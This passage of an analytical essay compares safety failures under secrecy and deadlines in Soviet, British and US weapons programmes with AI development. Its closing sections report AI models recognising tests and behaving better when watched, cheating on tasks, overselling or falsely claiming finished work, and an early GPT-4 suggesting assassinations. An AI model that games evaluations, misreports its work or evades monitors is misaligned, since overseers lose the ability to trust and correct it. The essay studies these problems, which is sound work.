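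Officially, a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel had caused the accident, so stations with sound channels had no reason to worry. Yusov and colleagues rely mostly on memoirs, but a Soviet commission had already concluded in 1991 that the people running RBMK stations never learned the real causes. Its findings appear in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote its main part.

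Some of the lessons did reach the other stations. After the accident, engineers added control rods and automatic controls, and the operating rules required the reactor to keep absorbing capacity equivalent to at least 15 rods. But the rules described this minimum as a way to keep the power evenly spread, without mentioning that the emergency shutdown system might fail below it. The Soviet commission thought that operators who knew this might not have agreed to guard against it by hand. Feynman had refused to give the staff at Oak Ridge rules without the reasons for them, but the Soviet operators were given such a rule. On 26 April 1986, the crew at Chernobyl went below the minimum while preparing for a test.

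The control rods also had a design flaw that meant pressing the emergency button could at first increase the power. The rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move back in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The IAEA panel thinks this was probably decisive in destroying the reactor, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

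Secrecy doesn't explain why this flaw remained in 1986. Engineers had found it in late 1983 while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl. The chief designer informed all the RBMK stations and said he would correct it, but he made no changes, and the stations did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The weapons ministry's own experts had asked for a faster shutdown system in 1976, but the reactors got one only after the disaster. The Soviet Union had also not acted on the public lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

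The panel still thinks a proper independent review would surely have exposed the design's faults. Reviewers could also have asked why nobody had fixed the rods, but without such a review the designers could let the matter drop.

### When people act on a false explanation

A cover story can do more harm than silence, because people act on it. At Sverdlovsk, the story about infected meat led health teams to give antibiotics to the victims' families and not to their workmates, who were in more danger. With no explanation, doctors might have kept looking for one.

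The Soviet account of Chernobyl misled investigators too. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the disaster on a very unlikely series of violations by the operators and left out the flaw in the control rods. The investigators found this account plausible and based their first report on it. Outsiders began to suspect the rods when some analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the published information. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

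INSAG-7 withdrew several of the accusations. For example, the operators had been accused of breaking a rule against running the reactor at very low power, but no such rule existed at the time. The panel still blamed them for other decisions, especially changing the test on the spot. Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors, including the rods, so deceiving foreigners did not prevent the repair, but it left foreign experts giving advice based on a false account.

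Secrecy about Mayak had a similar effect abroad. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes an American study that concluded the reported 1957 disaster there was more probably "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor". Soviet files later proved this badly wrong.

### Nobody outside to complain to

A worker whose manager ignores a warning can sometimes go to a journalist, a court or a member of parliament. Soviet bioweapons scientists had none of these options. Smithson describes how censors, some of them inside the defence ministry and the KGB, reviewed everything before publication. The parliament approved whatever the Communist Party had already decided, and special judges and lawyers handled the programme's legal affairs. The KGB also spied constantly on the staff. Many scientists objected to the work on moral grounds but believed they could not safely resign, so they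 were unlikely to complain about a safety problem such as a faulty filter.

Civilian reactors had little independent supervision either. The Soviet Union created a state committee for nuclear safety only three years before Chernobyl, and the committee was part of the same state apparatus that built and ran the power stations.

Organisations can improve without outside pressure, as the nuclear plants did in preventing accidental chain reactions, but outsiders matter more when the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear. The scientists who tested the soil around Rocky Flats could publish their findings, while anyone who tried to do the same along the Techa River in the 1950s would have risked arrest.

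### What secrecy is good for

Secrecy can keep a dangerous technology from an enemy. Feynman joined the bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the weapon first, and the Germans seem to have learned very little about the American work. The Soviet Union learned a great deal, partly from Klaus Fuchs. Fuchs was a trusted scientist at Los Alamos, so keeping the workers at Oak Ridge ignorant could not have stopped him.

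Secrecy also helps to prevent theft and misuse. Nobody can take back a published method for making a germ more dangerous, and Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales of nuclear technology show the danger of someone passing on what he knows. Even this protection depends on people reporting problems. Feynman kept complaining at meetings that important documents sat in cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and Los Alamos eventually got better cabinets. To draw attention to a hole in the fence, he repeatedly walked out through the gate and came back in through the hole, and the guards' first reaction was to try to jail him.

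People may also speak more frankly in private. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere admitted in a secret report that their argument needed more work. They might have been less willing to tell a frightened public. Safety staff from Fort Detrick and other army sites first compared their accidents at meetings that required a security clearance. American aviation has a system that combines privacy with openness. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons.

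These examples suggest that the effect on safety depends mainly on what people hide and from whom:

| What people hide | What this can prevent | How it affects danger signals |
|---|---|---|
| Designs and materials, from outsiders | Theft, misuse and help to rivals | Does little harm if independent experts can get access |
| The nature of the work, from the people doing it | Leaks by staff | Workers may not recognise a danger |
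| Accidents, from other sites | Embarrassment and some leaks | Other sites may repeat the mistake |
| True causes, from doctors and investigators | Embarrassment, or exposure of an illegal programme | People may treat or repair the wrong thing |
| The name of the person reporting | Retaliation | More people may report, but follow-up questions are harder |

A leader can't always separate safety information from information that would help someone build a weapon. To make Oak Ridge safe, the colonel had to let Feynman reveal some physics that was also useful for building a bomb. But the staff needed only physics that was elementary by Los Alamos standards, and they could learn it without seeing the bomb's design. Hiding the causes of the Leningrad accident from Chernobyl's operators is much harder to justify, because they were about to run the same kind of reactor and the secrecy mainly protected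 its designers' reputation.

### Kokotajlo's argument about secret AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, applied similar reasoning to AI in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that the company that first builds it will hide it for some months while using it to develop even more powerful systems. AI companies already have unreleased models, and Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that it typically took three to nine months for the public to hear about a new capability.

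Kokotajlo predicts that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. An equally small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information. If the president supported the project, he might regard a whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo is most worried about faults that make an AI try to stop people from noticing and correcting them. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that this small group wrongly believes to be safe.

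Having more reviewers could make a fault more likely to be found. If each reviewer independently had a 1 per cent chance of spotting it, 30 reviewers would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding it, and 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance. The gain would be smaller in practice because reviewers often share the same training and assumptions. But outsiders are less likely to share the company's blind spots or its wish to believe that the system is ready.

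One objection to openness is that it would help thieves and rivals. Kokotajlo accepts that openness has drawbacks and proposes a compromise. The company would keep secret its model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief would need to copy the model). But it would publish what its best internal systems could do and why it thinks they are safe, and let its employees criticise that reasoning in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. He argues that the Chinese government would probably find out about the project anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did.

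That comparison supports publishing the safety arguments more than it supports such wide access. A spy may learn that a system exists without learning everything it can do, and a rival with access can train its own model on the system's answers without stealing the weights. Companies could reduce this risk by first giving access to a few hundred carefully chosen researchers, still far more than the few dozen insiders Kokotajlo expects.

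Openness might also make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports his old view, because its teams cut more corners when they can see how close the others are. He later came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever they were told. That may be too strong, since a government that learned of a breakthrough could still find more money and computing power. But Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can restrain each other more easily when they cannot hide their newest capabilities. Openness is therefore more likely to slow a race if all the leading developers practise it and can respond to one another.

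Even then, outsiders might find a fault but be unable to get it fixed. Every RBMK station was warned about the rods, but the warnings did not get them changed. Kokotajlo concedes that more people would inform the decisions but the same small group would still make them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay argued that telling the president or the public would not spread power very far, because power would stay with whoever chose the AI's goals.

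## How haste and hierarchy defeat caution

A warning can reach the right people and still change nothing, as happened with the RBMK control rods. Those people may be too rushed or too afraid of their superiors to act on it.

### What a deadline does

Suppose the manager of a missile test has promised to launch by the end of the month. Ten checks remain, and each would take two days and remove a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If he does them all, the launch slips by twenty days and everyone up to the minister notices. If he skips one, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, and he never finds out whether the check mattered. Skipping all ten leaves nearly a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but he may never consider the total risk, because he thinks about the checks one at a time.

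A deadline makes precautions more costly. In the earlier example of a company with no rivals, the company would stop at a risk of 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent if a deadline made every precaution five times as costly. Deadlines come from rivals, as in the race models, but also from anniversaries, budgets and impatient leaders.

Getting away with a risk also changes what people think is normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. In 1981 engineers found that gas had eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight. They studied the damage, decided the safety margin was large enough, and carried on. The erosion came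 back on later flights, sometimes worse, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that the shuttle could tolerate it.

The night before Challenger's last launch was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather because cold stiffens the boosters' rubber seals. Slides from NASA (2021) quote the reply of Larry Mulloy, the agency's booster manager: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" A Thiokol executive then told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. By 11 p.m. the company was recommending a launch. The accident grounded the shuttles for 32 months.

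Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find them knowingly breaking rules to keep to the schedule. They and the engineers had together come to see the erosion as an acceptable risk. This is a problem for the self-interest argument, because having more to lose can deter managers only if they realize they are gambling.

Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before the accident were too few to show who was right, because even at 1 in 100 the shuttle had a 79 per cent chance of completing them all. Feynman compared relying on such a record to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette and taking comfort from that about the next.

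### The death of Marshal Nedelin

In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's NASA history of the Soviet space programme, points out that this was untrue of missiles that could reach America. The first such missile had proved a poor weapon, so a great deal depended on its successor, the R-16, which Mikhail Yangel was designing.

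Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin commanded the Soviet missile forces and chaired the commission that oversaw the tests. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), work was ahead of schedule for a July 1961 launch when Nedelin moved the deadline forward to 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

The first R-16 reached its launch pad at Tyuratam (now Baikonur), in Kazakhstan, on 21 October. Two days later the crew filled it with poisonous, highly corrosive propellants that ignited on contact with each other. Everyone who wasn't needed should have left before fuelling began. But RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, which draws on memoirs and declassified documents, reports that Nedelin and Yangel stayed, along with about 150 others. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, did not feel able to enforce the rules in front of Nedelin, his boss.

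The rocket soon began to leak more than two drops a second. The managers called this acceptable and assigned people to contain it. Then a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of seals, which let propellant into the pipes of the first stage. After that, the rocket could stay fuelled for only two days. A few minutes later, some of the devices on one engine's valves fired on their own, and part of the power supply failed.

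The safe choice was to drain the rocket and take it away. Nobody had written a procedure for this, and the corrosive propellant would have made the rocket useless for another attempt. Gerchik said his team proposed it anyway and their superiors refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance to do this in a nuclear war. Technicians replaced the faulty parts while the rocket stood full of propellant.

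On 24 October the commission was supposed to watch from a wooden terrace 800 metres away. When the launch team announced another half-hour delay, Nedelin went to the pad to find out what was going on, and many of his subordinates followed him. Witnesses said the Kremlin had telephoned him at least twice that day to ask when the rocket would fly. Gerchik had a chair brought for him, and Nedelin sat 15 to 20 metres from the rocket. Gerchik also asked him to move away for safety, according to memoirs quoted in *Russia marks 50 years since horrific space launch disaster* (Smolchenko, 2010). Nedelin answered, "Am I not the officer just like the rest?"

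To save time, the technicians were running several tests and launch preparations at once. After one of the tests, someone left a switching device in the wrong position. Turning it back to zero would have been harmless earlier, but by now the rocket's batteries were on and the seals in the second stage had burst. As the switch turned, it opened a valve and started the second-stage engine, whose flame burned through the full tank below. The rocket exploded half an hour before the planned launch, with some 250 people nearby. The fence around the pad trapped many of those who ran. Yangel survived because a general had just taken him away for a cigarette. One of the engineers who went with them had been hoping to talk him into another delay.

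Secrecy made things worse even after the disaster. According to RussianSpaceWeb, officials would not tell the local hospital what chemical had poisoned the survivors until the doctors had asked several times. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to give the same explanation. The first Soviet press account appeared in April 1989 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, said only that "a significant number" of people had died.

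The death toll is still disputed. An official list from four days after the explosion names 74 dead and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 people who later died of their injuries and two soldiers whose bodies were found later, which makes 92. A Russian state commission in 1994 counted only four later deaths, for a total of 78. The Russian space agency and *Challenge to Apollo* both give the rocket designer Boris Chertok's figure of 126, though the agency accepts that the toll could be anywhere between 60 and 150. Chertok's figure is very close to the 123 dead and injured on the official list, so he may have counted both. A toll of between 78 and 92 seems most likely.

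No case in the weapons record is harder for the self-interest argument. Nedelin had the authority to stop the launch, knew that the rocket was leaking and faulty, and had his own life at stake. A follower of Waltz could reply that the person really in charge was Khrushchev, who was asking for results from the safety of Moscow. Nedelin may also have misjudged the danger, since the official investigation found that the managers had been too confident in the rocket and had made decisions without proper analysis. But he didn't need to sit beside the rocket to please Khrushchev. His answer to Gerchik suggests that he thought an officer should share his men's danger, or at least not be seen avoiding it.

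Nedelin made his men less safe by sharing the danger. If he had gone to the terrace and stayed there, Gerchik could have cleared the pad, and an engine fault might have destroyed a rocket and killed a few people. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) explains the disaster more broadly, arguing that cultural and political values had corrupted how the programme managed safety. That fits the evidence, although several people asked for a delay despite those values.

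Leonid Brezhnev, who led the investigation, said that the guilty had already been punished. His commission recommended better safety measures and asked for the tests to resume in November. The R-16 made its first successful flight on 2 February 1961, five months ahead of the original target, so a few weeks' delay in October would still have left the programme ahead of schedule.

### The fire at Windscale

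Britain's hurry to build a hydrogen bomb contributed to its worst nuclear accident. In the early 1950s Britain started two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium. Fans cooled each reactor by blowing air through its core and up a tall chimney. During construction the physicist Terence Price warned at a meeting that a burst fuel cartridge could send radioactive dust out with the air. Others there dismissed his concern, and it was left out of the minutes. But John Cockcroft, who led the project, was alarmed enough to order filters for the chimneys. They were expensive and caused delays, and people called them Cockcroft's Folly.

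The government wanted its hydrogen bomb quickly, because a ban on nuclear tests might take effect from 1958. It had no time to build a new reactor to make the extra material it needed, so Windscale's staff had to use one designed for another purpose. Adapting the reactor put more flammable material in its core and made the core run hotter. Technical staff warned of the danger more than once, but their superiors dismissed the warnings.

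The staff had also got used to things going wrong. Used fuel was supposed to drop into a water channel behind the reactor, but it missed so often that workers routinely went in with shovels to push it back. The graphite in the core also stored up energy, which the operators had to release from time to time by heating the reactor. During the ninth release, which began on 7 October 1957, most of the core seemed to be cooling too early, so they heated it again the next day. Their thermometers were in the places that had been hottest under the original design, but the changes had moved the hot spots.

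On 10 October two men in protective clothing took out an inspection plug and saw red-hot fuel. The reactor had probably been burning for almost two days. Tom Tuohy, one of the managers, repeatedly climbed to the top of the building to look at the flames, which exposed him to a lot of radiation. Carbon dioxide had no effect on the fire. Water could have caused an explosion, but he had nothing else left to try, so he ordered the hoses on. The fire died down on 11 October, after he had also cut off the air.

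Cockcroft's filters caught about 95 per cent of the radioactive dust. The authorities evacuated nobody, but within days they began destroying the milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland, and they continued for about a month. Most villages on the Techa had waited years for clean water. In 1988 the government estimated that the fire would eventually cause about 100 deaths from cancer. A 2024 study found no increase in thyroid cancer among people who had been young children in the area, so the true number may be lower.

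Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the inquiry, which took ten days. He praised the way the staff had fought the fire but concluded that they had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, and he severely criticised the organisation. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published a milder account and withheld the full report, which came out in 1988. Richard Wakeford, whose journal has since printed the report, explains in IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* that Britain was negotiating to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. Macmillan feared that the failings it described would put the Americans off. Cooperation resumed in 1958.

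The official explanation for the fire was an "error of judgment" by the operators, some of whom had risked their lives to put it out. Decades later, the historian Lorna Arnold went through the secret papers and concluded that the precise cause was still unclear, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It could have been a uranium cartridge or one of the cartridges the staff had added for the hydrogen bomb.

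Macmillan had an interest in removing the danger, and his government did so by never restarting either reactor. But a leader who needs others to believe that his programme is competent also has a selfish reason to hide why it failed and to let junior people take the blame.

### Why bad news stops on the way up

Fear of blame makes operators hide their mistakes, and it also affects their bosses, who have to decide whether to tell the next person up. If each of five levels of management passes on 80 per cent of the bad news it hears, only about a third reaches the leader. He may then assume all is well and set a tighter deadline.

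Harsh punishment gives people a reason to be careful, but it also makes them more afraid to admit a mistake. The fear is likely to have the stronger effect wherever the leader has to learn of a mistake from the person who made it. The Mayak supervisor who went back in alone in 1968 is probably an example.

Leaders can also deprive themselves of good advice through their appointments. Sagan argues in his book with Waltz that rulers who fear a coup promote officers for personal loyalty rather than skill, and that some unpopular governments avoid creating competent armed forces because competent officers might overthrow them. Scientists can pose a milder version of this threat, because experts whose objections are worth hearing usually have reputations of their own, which makes them harder to control.

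### Nuclear programmes under personal rule

The political scientist Jacques Hymans noticed that nuclear weapons programmes had become slower, even though the technology was no longer new. All seven countries that started a serious programme before 1970 got the bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, taking about 17 years. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans puts much of the blame on management. Many of the later programmes belonged to rulers who governed through personal favour and fear, and interfered in the work until their scientists lost the habits that made them good at it.

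Iraq is his main example. In 1979 Saddam Hussein's police arrested and tortured Hussain al-Shahristani, one of the country's leading nuclear scientists, who spent eleven years in prison. When his colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar protested, the regime detained him too, then released him after about twenty months to lead its secret uranium enrichment work. Few scientists who had watched this would have been eager to tell Saddam that his plans were unrealistic.

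Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Unclear Physics* (2016), after interviewing Iraqi and Libyan scientists and reading documents no other researcher had seen. She found that Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi had weaker control over their nuclear programmes than outsiders assumed, because they had protected themselves by undermining the institutions a leader needs to supervise complicated work. Iraq's scientists set their own direction for much of the 1980s, and the leadership was slow to find out how little they had achieved. The programme sped up after Hussein Kamal, who later ordered the rush to produce biological weapons, took charge, and by the Gulf War it was fairly close to a bomb. Libya had far fewer engineers and hardly any functioning state, because Gaddafi had dismantled much of it in the name of direct popular rule. When he gave up the programme in 2003,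 some of the equipment he had bought was still in its crates.

Hymans mainly blames leaders who interfered, while Braut-Hegghammer blames leaders who could not supervise. Their books are about failures to build weapons, not accidents, so they are only indirect evidence on safety. But Saddam and Gaddafi had strong reasons to want to know whether their bomb programs were making progress. If they could not easily find out even that, they were unlikely to hear about safety problems such as a faulty valve.

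Personal rule doesn't always make a programme fail. Stalin was as frightening as any of these rulers, and he had a bomb four years after ordering his scientists to hurry. He demanded plutonium by a certain date and got it, while the workers at Mayak received enormous doses of radiation. A ruler like that could perhaps have obtained safety the same way, if he had cared about it and had some way to check. Incompetence can also make a programme less dangerous to everyone else, because equipment that is never unpacked can't leak.

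### A live warhead across China

In October 1966 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's nuclear weapons programme, had a missile carry a live nuclear warhead some 800 kilometres across the country. The test succeeded, but a failure in flight could have scattered radioactive material over people's homes or, at worst, set off a nuclear explosion there.

Sagan writes in his book with Waltz that Nie understood this. The Cultural Revolution had begun, and Mao's young radicals were attacking experts and officials all over China. Nie went ahead because he thought a spectacular success would keep them out of the nuclear programme. Chinese accounts say that, as precautions, engineers first flew the missile without nuclear material and officials moved people out from under its path. The Soviet Union had already taken such a risk in 1956, when it flew a live warhead over its own territory.

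Nie's decision had some merit. Hymans gives him much of the credit for shielding China's scientists from politics, and a nuclear laboratory in the hands of Red Guards might have been far more dangerous than one missile flight. Nie understood and cared about the risk of the flight, but he feared the danger from inside his own government more, and he reduced that danger by putting the people under the flight path at risk. When a leader's survival depends on looking successful this month, he won't wait even if he understands the danger accurately.

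### When hierarchy helps

Someone still needs the authority to clear a launch pad, and a chain of command carries out a leader's cautious orders as efficiently as his impatient ones. If Nedelin had ordered everyone into the bunkers, they would have gone, and much faster than if they had voted on it.

The same Soviet rocket programme shows this. On 7 September 1960, less than seven weeks before the explosion, Yangel's rival Sergei Korolev and ten other designers signed a plan for the first human spaceflight. *Challenge to Apollo* calls the plan's concern for the pilot's safety remarkable. Korolev made it clear that the missile industry's usual habits were not good enough, and that everyone down to the lowest-ranking assembly worker was responsible for the cosmonaut's life. The leadership wanted a flight that December to beat the Americans, but accepted a delay when unmanned tests went wrong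 and the R-16 disaster held up the work. Yuri Gagarin flew safely in April 1961. Nedelin had chaired the commission for this project as well, and the engineers and the secrecy were much the same in both cases, but the leaders could not call the human spaceflight a success if the pilot died.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley asked why some organisations have so few accidents even though their work is very dangerous. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, where aircraft land within a minute or so of each other on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is barely out of school, and many leave every year.

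The researchers found that a carrier runs on strict ranks and constant drill, but that authority shifts when the deck gets busy. Whoever can best see a problem then makes the decision, and even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. In a story they like to tell, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The commanders sent the airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they honoured the sailor at a formal ceremony.

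Sagan doubts that many organisations can keep this up. In his book with Waltz, he identifies three methods high-reliability theorists recommend: plenty of backups, learning by trial and error, and a strong culture of discipline. He thinks each can backfire. A strong shared culture may lead people to care too much about their organisation's reputation, despise outsiders and critics, and cover for one another. The missile officers at Malmstrom in 1962 were highly trained and disciplined, but someone there still altered the evidence.

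American submarines are a good test of who is right, because they are secret, military and hierarchical. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 of them to causes other than combat. The last, the *Thresher*, sank with 129 people on board. The navy then set up a programme called SUBSAFE, whose inspectors check every part that keeps the sea out and do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been through the full programme. The Soviet navy was just as hierarchical and in more of a hurry. In July 1961 the reactor on its new submarine K-19 lost its cooling at sea. The builders had not installed a backup cooling system, so the crew improvised one next to the reactor, and eight of them died of radiation within weeks.

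So hierarchy can make people careful, but only if the leader accepts delays and thanks the people who cause them, and if inspectors' careers don't depend on the deadline. The navy gave its inspectors that independence only after losing the *Thresher*. A carrier's crew can also learn from thousands of landings in which most mistakes are small, but the R-16 had never flown, so the people around it had no earlier launches to learn from.

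## How far the weapons record carries over to AI

AI differs from the weapons in the secret programmes in several ways that affect how careful its developers are likely to be. For example, an AI system can follow instructions, unlike a germ, and may behave differently when it is being inspected, unlike a missile. Some of these differences favour the self-interest argument and others weaken it.

### Who gets hurt

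Leaders of weapons programmes could protect themselves by keeping dangerous work far away. Soviet officials apparently moved a germ institute away from Moscow after plague reached the city. Iraqi officials judged their Salman Pak site too close to Baghdad for large-scale production, and in 1988 they built their main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, in the desert about 60 kilometres from the city. In both cases, leaders acting in their own interest protected themselves but left the workers in danger.

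Distance would not protect anyone from an AI system that could copy itself between computers. MIRI notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI. It adds that many experts expect a rogue superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to destroy its host nation along with all the others. If these experts are right, leaders have a stronger personal reason to prevent the worst AI failures than they had to prevent a germ leak.

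For smaller failures, though, AI developers have less personal reason to be careful than weapons scientists had. When Nikolai Ustinov picked up a syringe at Vector, his own life depended on his being careful. An AI agent that corrupts a foreign hospital's records does not injure the engineers who built it.

Leaders of weapons programmes were also quicker to pay for protection against disloyalty than against accidents, and a disobedient AI is more like a mutinous officer than an equipment failure. A ruler who sees it that way may insist on strict control. But loyalty is difficult to check, because a disloyal officer can act loyal until he has a chance to rebel. An AI system might do the same, since its trainers can reward only the behaviour they see.

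### Control that pays for itself

Airlocks and exhaust filters did not make Soviet germ weapons more effective. An AI system, by contrast, has to follow instructions to be worth having. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, use "alignment" to mean how far a system acts as its developer intended, and point out that the same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can improve its summaries and also teach it to refuse harmful requests.

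This makes AI developers more likely to invest in control than the managers of a germ laboratory, and it applies just as much to hostile developers. For example, an army that builds an AI system to attack enemy networks needs it to leave the army's own networks alone. But Guest and colleagues warn that if a developer wants to misuse its system, better alignment makes the system more dangerous to everyone else.

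In the earlier example of a company with no rivals, control cost one dollar per unit of effort, and the company stopped at a 2 per cent risk of disaster. Suppose each dollar spent on control also brings in 60 cents from customers. Control then costs the company 40 cents on the dollar, so it reduces the risk to 0.8 per cent. Someone who counted everyone's losses would still want a risk a hundred times lower, because cheaper control would lead them to reduce the risk further too. The company's risk falls only if the measures customers pay for are the ones that prevent a disaster.

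A developer can make an AI model very obliging without making it safe. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. One tester found that it tried to satisfy any request, however appalling. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field. OpenAI did not release that version. The example is about misuse, not loss of control.

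Developers are least likely to recoup what they spend on controls that guard against rare, large failures. These include training a system not to seek more power than its task requires, and watching for behaviour it has never shown before. Restricting which computers an agent can reach may even make it less useful. Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect such work because rivals press them to spend the money elsewhere and because much of the harm would fall on other people. Companies also can't easily tell whether the work has made a disaster less likely, whereas they can quickly find out whether customers prefer a new model.

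### Whether failure shows

The people running weapons programmes could hardly miss an accidental chain reaction, but they could easily overlook a cancer that took decades to appear. AI failures may be even harder to notice, because a model may behave well only when its inputs look like a test, whereas radiation levels don't depend on whether anyone is measuring them.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of runs of one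 pre-release evaluation. Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a choice it made. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to trust a good audit result.

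In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave an Anthropic model a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick study of a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

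In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were feigning good behavior when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. But telling it what the test was for substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line included both the fact that it was a test and what the benchmark measured.

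Tests can mislead in either direction, but a misleading pass is more dangerous than a misleading failure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, while an unsafe one that can't recognise the test passes one time in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2 per cent. But if an unsafe model can recognise the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only from 20 to about 18 per cent. A developer who doesn't realise how weak this evidence is will take the pass as good news and release the model.

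AI models that can tell when they are being tested are a problem for developers everywhere. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as well as American models do. A secretive developer would have fewer outsiders to tell it that its tests had stopped working.

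AI has one advantage over germs and plutonium, because developers can keep a written record of nearly everything a system does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January incident that the company missed in its first search and found in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. Soviet investigators had no comparable record at Aralsk. But a developer has to want to search its records, and the January incident went unnoticed for months even at a company that studies such failures.

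On balance, AI developers are less likely to take care because failures are hard to see. They can't respond to a danger they haven't noticed, and a good test result gives them a reason to stop looking.

### Whether a remedy exists

The people running weapons programmes mostly knew how to prevent accidents, or could find out. At Sverdlovsk, workers could have prevented the accident by putting the filters back before they turned on the equipment. Staff at plutonium plants learned to use vessels in which a chain reaction could not easily start. Such measures usually worked when leaders cared enough to pay for them.

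Nobody has a comparable remedy for very capable AI. MIRI quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI and prevent it from "going rogue". OpenAI explained that its methods relied on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise an AI much smarter than themselves. That statement is three years old and concerns future systems, but Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that developers still cannot guarantee that today's most advanced systems will behave as intended.

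Everyday faults in AI systems also suggest that the difficulty of controlling them is partly technical. MIRI cites an AI researcher, Greenblatt, who wrote in 2026 that AI systems regularly oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. Customers dislike this, so companies have a strong commercial reason to stop it. If they still haven't managed to, a developer's strong desire for control may not be enough to achieve it.

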